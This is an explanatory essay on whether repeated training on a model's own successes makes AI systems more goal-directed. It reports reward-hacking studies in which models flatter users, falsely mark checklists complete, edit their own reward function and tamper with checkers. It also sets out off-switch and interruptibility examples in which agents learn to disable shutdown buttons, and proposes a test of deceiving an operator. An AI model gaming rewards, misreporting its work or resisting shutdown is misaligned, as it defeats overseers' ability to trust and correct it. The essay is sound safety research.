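Researchers used AI to solve several famous mathematical problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, according to *Live Science* in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

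No one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy, so these systems are not limited to the level of human demonstrations, and the average-skill limit does not apply to them. The results also strongly support the claim that AI systems can sustain longer chains of reasoning, since a proof of this length must combine very many correct steps.

These results are weaker evidence about the loop, because other things contributed to them. The models had been pretrained on a large part of human mathematics. The Navier–Stokes agents' work amounted to a very large search, which needed only one success among many failures. People also helped. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

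Some results involved little human guidance. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. The limited prompting makes it less likely that people supplied the decisive ideas, but it does not show how much the model learned in pretraining and how much reinforcement learning added.

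To isolate the loop's effect, researchers would have to give a model from before reinforcement learning the same search, proof checker and guidance as the trained one, and compare what the two can prove. Even then, the earlier model might fail only because it made too many mistakes to finish a long proof. To find out whether training had added a new idea, researchers would have to pick out the decisive steps in the trained model's proof and check whether the earlier model ever proposes them, as Yang did for physics problems.

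## Whether repeated training makes models pursue goals more

A model can get better at finishing long problems without becoming more inclined to pursue a goal. Researchers disagree about whether repeatedly training a model on its own successes changes what it aims at or only improves how well it does what it already did.

John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, argued in an Alignment Forum comment on gwern's post *Decision Transformer Tool AIs Are Secret Agent AIs* that a model can become more goal-directed when developers repeatedly reinforce its own samples. Schulman considers a model trained to predict a fixed dataset already somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate people who pursue goals. But it must also cover everything else those people might do. Repeated reinforcement can trade some of that coverage for quality, and Schulman equates higher quality with more goal-directedness.

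*Power seeking agents will likely be developed* makes the stronger prediction that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn simulators into "consequentialists", systems that choose actions for their results. Such systems would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, defends the opposing view in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, arguing that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not they were aimed at getting it. Another commenter compares this to evolution, which selected human genes for spreading, although people don't try to have as many children as possible. On this view, the loop strengthens whatever the model was doing when it succeeded, so it would strengthen a goal only if the model was already pursuing one.

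The two views make different predictions about the commute. If someone tells the trained model that the express now runs an hour late, a model that aims to arrive on time should take the bus that same morning, while one with a sharpened habit should keep boarding the express until further training changes it. The predictions also differ if the model finds that it can edit the attendance record. If training gave it the goal of being recorded as punctual, it should make the edit even though no earlier success involved one, whereas a habit of catching trains gives it no reason to.

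There is good evidence that models lose coverage. RAFT++'s answers became less varied as it trained, and after online practice the Hopper model behaved nearly the same way whatever return the user requested. But a model can lose variety without gaining a goal, since random sampling alone can eliminate equally good wordings.

The dispute matters for a proposal in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The post argues that fine-tuning an imitator with a standard policy gradient would probably ruin the safety advantages of imitation, and it considers the online decision transformer as an alternative. Filtered cloning, at least, differs little from a policy gradient, since a small step of imitation on fresh successes points in the same direction. But a decision transformer relabels its failures instead of discarding them, so this equivalence doesn't show whether it, too, is close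 to a policy gradient.

### A score for using one's abilities

Many measures of goal-directedness reward good performance, so any training that works will raise them. Everitt and colleagues try to separate effort from ability by comparing a model's score with the best score its abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random choices}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{score of random choices}}.$$

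A value of 1 means the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model must build the highest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. To find out what the model could achieve, the researchers first ask it only to estimate heights, then simulate the towers it would build if its errors were as large as in those estimates. The score is the model's actual improvement over a random pair divided by the simulated improvement. If the simulated towers averaged 16.8 cm and the model's real towers averaged 16.2 cm, its score would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

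Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to eliminate the difference.

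The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks and largely matched their persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling, which suggests that the score captures a fairly stable trait. However, the study did not compare models before and after any training. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the environment's replies. The score measures only how much a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so it would miss a goal acquired in training.

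The card game from the section on small games shows what the score can and cannot reveal about the loop. Random players win 3/8 of their games, and a player who knows the rules can win every time. If we take that as the limit of the model's ability, the success rates in that section give these scores:

| Rounds of conditioning | Success rate | GD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.47 |
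| 2 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 9/10 | 0.84 |

By this definition, the loop makes the player steadily more goal-directed, as Schulman's view predicts. But the player is only a table of probabilities, and it would keep laying diamonds if we changed the rules so that three hearts won. Psychologists use a similar change to tell goal-directed behavior from habit in people and animals. They make an outcome less valuable and see whether the behavior that produced it stops. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of test but did not run one, and they concede that one of their backup measures, the number of measurements a model takes, can't distinguish deliberate behavior from habit.

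*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer. It changes an agent's environment in controlled ways and also looks for information about the goal in the network's internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. Running such tests after every round of the loop would give direct evidence on the dispute, but neither this study nor the one by Everitt and colleagues did so.

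### Copying honest solutions

Turner's view implies that training on two equally successful sets of attempts can have different effects if the model reached its successes by different reasoning. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with coding problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by handling the wrong test as a special case. They counted this as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

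1. **Generate.** GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. **Filter.** The researchers kept only honest solutions. They used a language model as the judge and also checked by hand, which left 146 examples.
3. **Retrain.** They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instruction deleted.

The retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although it had trained only on honest programs. This increase depended on deleting the instruction before training. When the researchers left it in, the hack rate fell, so the experiment does not show that a model which imitates its own honest successes will generally start to cheat. STaR's rationalization similarly removes a hint before training.

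The written reasoning that came with the honest programs still showed the influence of the instruction. About half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. A model that copied this behavior perfectly would always write an honest program, even after considering the tests. But a real model can learn to think about the tests more reliably than it learns to write an honest program afterward. Suppose a model originally thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts and hacks in half of those, for a hack rate of 5%. If training makes it think about passing the tests in 30% of its attempts and hack in 30% of those, the hack rate rises to 9%.

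The 146 examples also raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. The same arithmetic can explain both effects. A model that already thinks about the tests in 80% of attempts and hacks in half of those has a hack rate of 40%. If training moved it to the same point as before, thinking about the tests in 30% of attempts and hacking in 30% of those, its hack rate would fall to 9%. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

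These results are evidence against the idea that only outcomes matter, and they are hard to describe as a model developing a goal. The filter kept all hacked solutions out of the training data, so a model with the goal of passing the filter would have stopped hacking.

The experiment gives Turner only limited support, though. It supports the claim that training on a line of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common. One commenter distinguishes this from the claim that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the behavior, which doesn't follow because a network might learn to produce the same words by a different computation. The researchers also did not train on the programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the written reasoning.

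Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Azarbal has since described a way to use it in reverse, by generating attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then training on them under a prompt that tolerates it.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating provides better evidence for Schulman's side. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), which had found that a model trained on mild forms of gaming could go on to more serious ones, including editing its own reward function.

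Each training task rewarded worse behavior than the one before. GPT-4o-mini earned a high reward by agreeing with a user's philosophical opinions, then by praising bad poetry, and then by falsely reporting that the checklist for launching an expensive experiment was complete. The checklist task had two versions, which differed only in how the file presented the list. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the latest model on its high-reward attempts before moving to the next. They never trained on the last task, where the model could raise its score by rewriting the reward function and disabling the test that protected that function.

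They compared ordinary expert iteration, in which the model gets one try, with a version that allowed up to five tries and showed the model its reward after each. Both versions had the same budget of output tokens. The table gives the number of high-reward attempts they collected for training in each of three runs. A run ended if it produced fewer than ten of these attempts.

| Task | One try | Up to five tries |
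|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Praising bad poetry | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False checklist, first version | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False checklist, second version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

With one try, two of the three runs ended before the checklist tasks, and no model edited its reward function. With up to five tries, models in two runs edited it, but very rarely.

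The third one-try run shows how quickly the loop can spread a behavior. Before any training, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the second checklist in 10,000 single attempts. After training on two kinds of flattery and 19 false reports on the first checklist, it produced 342 false reports on the second within 100,000 tokens. The missing-actions limit would have stopped a loop that worked on the second checklist alone, but training on the easier tasks first let the model get past it, as shorter sums did for STaR.

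Editing a reward function and praising a poem have little in common except that both raise the score, so even a few cases of such editing suggest that the models had learned something about pursuing scores. But their prompt included the fact that they were in reinforcement learning, a description of the reward and the location of its code. A model might have cheated because it was imitating the kind of system described in the prompt. The two checklist tasks are also so similar that a habit of marking checklists complete would explain the generalization from one to the other.

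Feedback can change a model's behavior even without further training. McKee-Reid and colleagues let models repeatedly attempt the second checklist and reflect on their low rewards. GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2% of its series of attempts, and the highest rate among the four models tested was 97%. The models could already look for ways to raise a score when the prompt included one. Expert iteration then led them to use some of those methods without feedback.

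The design makes cheating look more likely than it would be in ordinary training, because only cheating could earn a high reward and so every example that passed the filter involved cheating. McKee-Reid and colleagues report that Denison and colleagues got similar results with a more realistic mixture of tasks. The newer study also used one small model and a small budget, and its results varied a lot between runs.

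Work from 2026 addresses the worry that these tasks were too artificial. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Since the correct answer is known, the researchers can count every hack. A small share of hacked attempts in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach open models to hack. A filter that relies on the checking program would let such attempts through, and every round would then train the model to copy them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four environments with different loopholes, including one where they could tamper with the reward and another where they graded themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

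Both views predict that a model will learn to use a loophole that training rewards, so its behavior outside the training task is more informative. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. Afterwards it also made more selfish choices when dividing money and gave more selfish answers on questionnaires.

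Comparing the same model before and after training is a strength of this design. The comparison shows that the effect of reinforcement learning spread beyond the game, but not that the model acquired the goal of a high payoff. It may instead have learned to act like a selfish person. A game in which cooperation gives the model a higher payoff could distinguish these explanations, because a model with that goal would cooperate and one that had learned to betray would not. The study also had no version of the model trained by imitation, so it doesn't show whether copying successes has the same effect.

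### Learning to avoid the off switch

The loop can also produce behavior that looks like self-preservation in a system with no goal. In an invented example, a software agent starts each job by either leaving its off switch working or disabling it. It always finishes the job unless someone stops it, but its operators try to stop one job in five for reasons unrelated to its work. Leaving the switch working therefore succeeds 80% of the time, and disabling it always succeeds. The starting policy disables the switch in 1% of jobs.

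The overall success rate is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.802. One exact round of success conditioning raises the share of jobs with a disabled switch to 0.01/0.802, or about 1.25%. Each further round multiplies the odds of a disabled switch by 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Rounds | Switch disabled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 81.7% |
| 21 | 52% | 90.5% |
| 30 | 89% | 97.8% |
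| 42 | 99% | 99.8% |

The success rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points in the first ten rounds, so a developer who watched nothing else could easily miss the change. With 1,000 successes per round, the first batch would contain about 12 jobs with a disabled switch, and random sampling would eliminate the behavior in only about one run in 100. If the behavior instead began at a rate of one in a million, most runs would lose it immediately.

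Developers can't avoid the problem by throwing out interrupted jobs instead of counting them as failures, because filtered cloning copies only successes and so excludes interrupted jobs under either rule. Out of 100,000 jobs, 99,000 leave the switch on and 79,200 of those finish, while all 1,000 jobs with a disabled switch finish. Under both rules, jobs with a disabled switch make up 1,000 of the 80,200 jobs in the training data.

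Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, likewise warn that removing interrupted attempts is likely to introduce a bias. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This cuts the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where it avoids being shut down without ever touching its off switch.

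They propose treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is what the agent does when interrupted, and $\theta$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. During training $\theta$ rises toward 1 but stays below it so that the agent can still explore. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, $\pi$ comes to act as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

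Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, which satisfies the definition, updates its estimate for an action toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The estimate assumes that the best available action comes next, even if an operator forces a different one. A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action that actually came next, so every forced stop lowers its estimate for whatever led there. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, though a simple modification makes it so.

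Ignoring discounting, Q-learning would give both choices in the off-switch example a value of 1, so it would not favor disabling the switch. Success conditioning uses what actually happened, so it gives the choice to leave the switch working a value of 0.8, as Sarsa would. The repeated loop is therefore not safely interruptible either.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to other algorithms and other ways of overriding an agent's actions. Some algorithms ignore the overrides completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid overrides that reduce their reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action tries to disable the off switch, while Q-learning does not.

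Q-learning's protection depends on the stop being recorded as an action. If someone cuts the power and the attempt ends there, the lost reward looks like a consequence of the agent's earlier actions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could press an emergency stop, which ended the attempt with no added penalty. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and this disrupted its original behavior so much that its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by no longer treating an intervention as the end of the task when they computed values.

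An agent can also learn to seek out and disable a button used to interrupt it. In a small simulated world in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earned reward by standing on a blue square, and an operator could press a button to move the agent away. When the operator did this during training, the agent eventually learned to walk to the button, disable it and return, giving up some reward at first to gain more later. It learned this later when the button was farther away, because random exploration took longer to reach it. *Enter the Matrix* proposes moving the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button, so that it keeps collecting reward there while the real machine stops.

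Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarizes a simpler remedy, which is to update the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. In the off-switch example, let $x$ be the estimated value of leaving the switch on. Four jobs in five return 1 and the fifth returns $x$, so the estimate settles where $x = 0.8 + 0.2x$, which gives $x = 1$ and removes the advantage of disabling the switch.

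A developer using filtered cloning could get the same result by giving each finished job with a working switch a weight of 1.25 to make up for the interrupted ones. This requires knowing how often interruptions occur, and it works only because the interruptions in the example don't depend on the agent's conduct. If operators stop the agent when it is about to cause harm, the uninterrupted jobs are the ones in which it behaved better, and giving them extra weight no longer restores the original mixture. The developer could instead reject every job in which the agent disabled the switch, but would need a reliable way to detect this.

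The agent in the example need not want to survive or even represent what a switch is. Disabling the switch becomes more common with repeated training because it tends to accompany success. This fits easily with both Turner's view and Schulman's, since the trained policy does choose what best serves completing jobs. Someone trying to stop the agent faces the same immediate problem on either view, but the two views differ on what the agent would do with an unfamiliar switch.

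Existing evidence from language models does not settle whether repeated training makes them pursue goals more. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also describes a 2026 evaluation in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The first result is based on answers to a questionnaire, and the second does not identify which part of training caused the behavior.

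A more direct experiment would put a language model through the loop with one kind of interruption, such as a stop command in a file it can edit. The researchers would then test it, without further training, on an interruption it could avoid only by a different kind of action, such as sending a misleading message to an operator. They would also train a second copy for the same number of rounds without interruptions, to check whether greater skill alone made the new action available. If only the first copy deceived the operator, it would have learned more than to edit a file.
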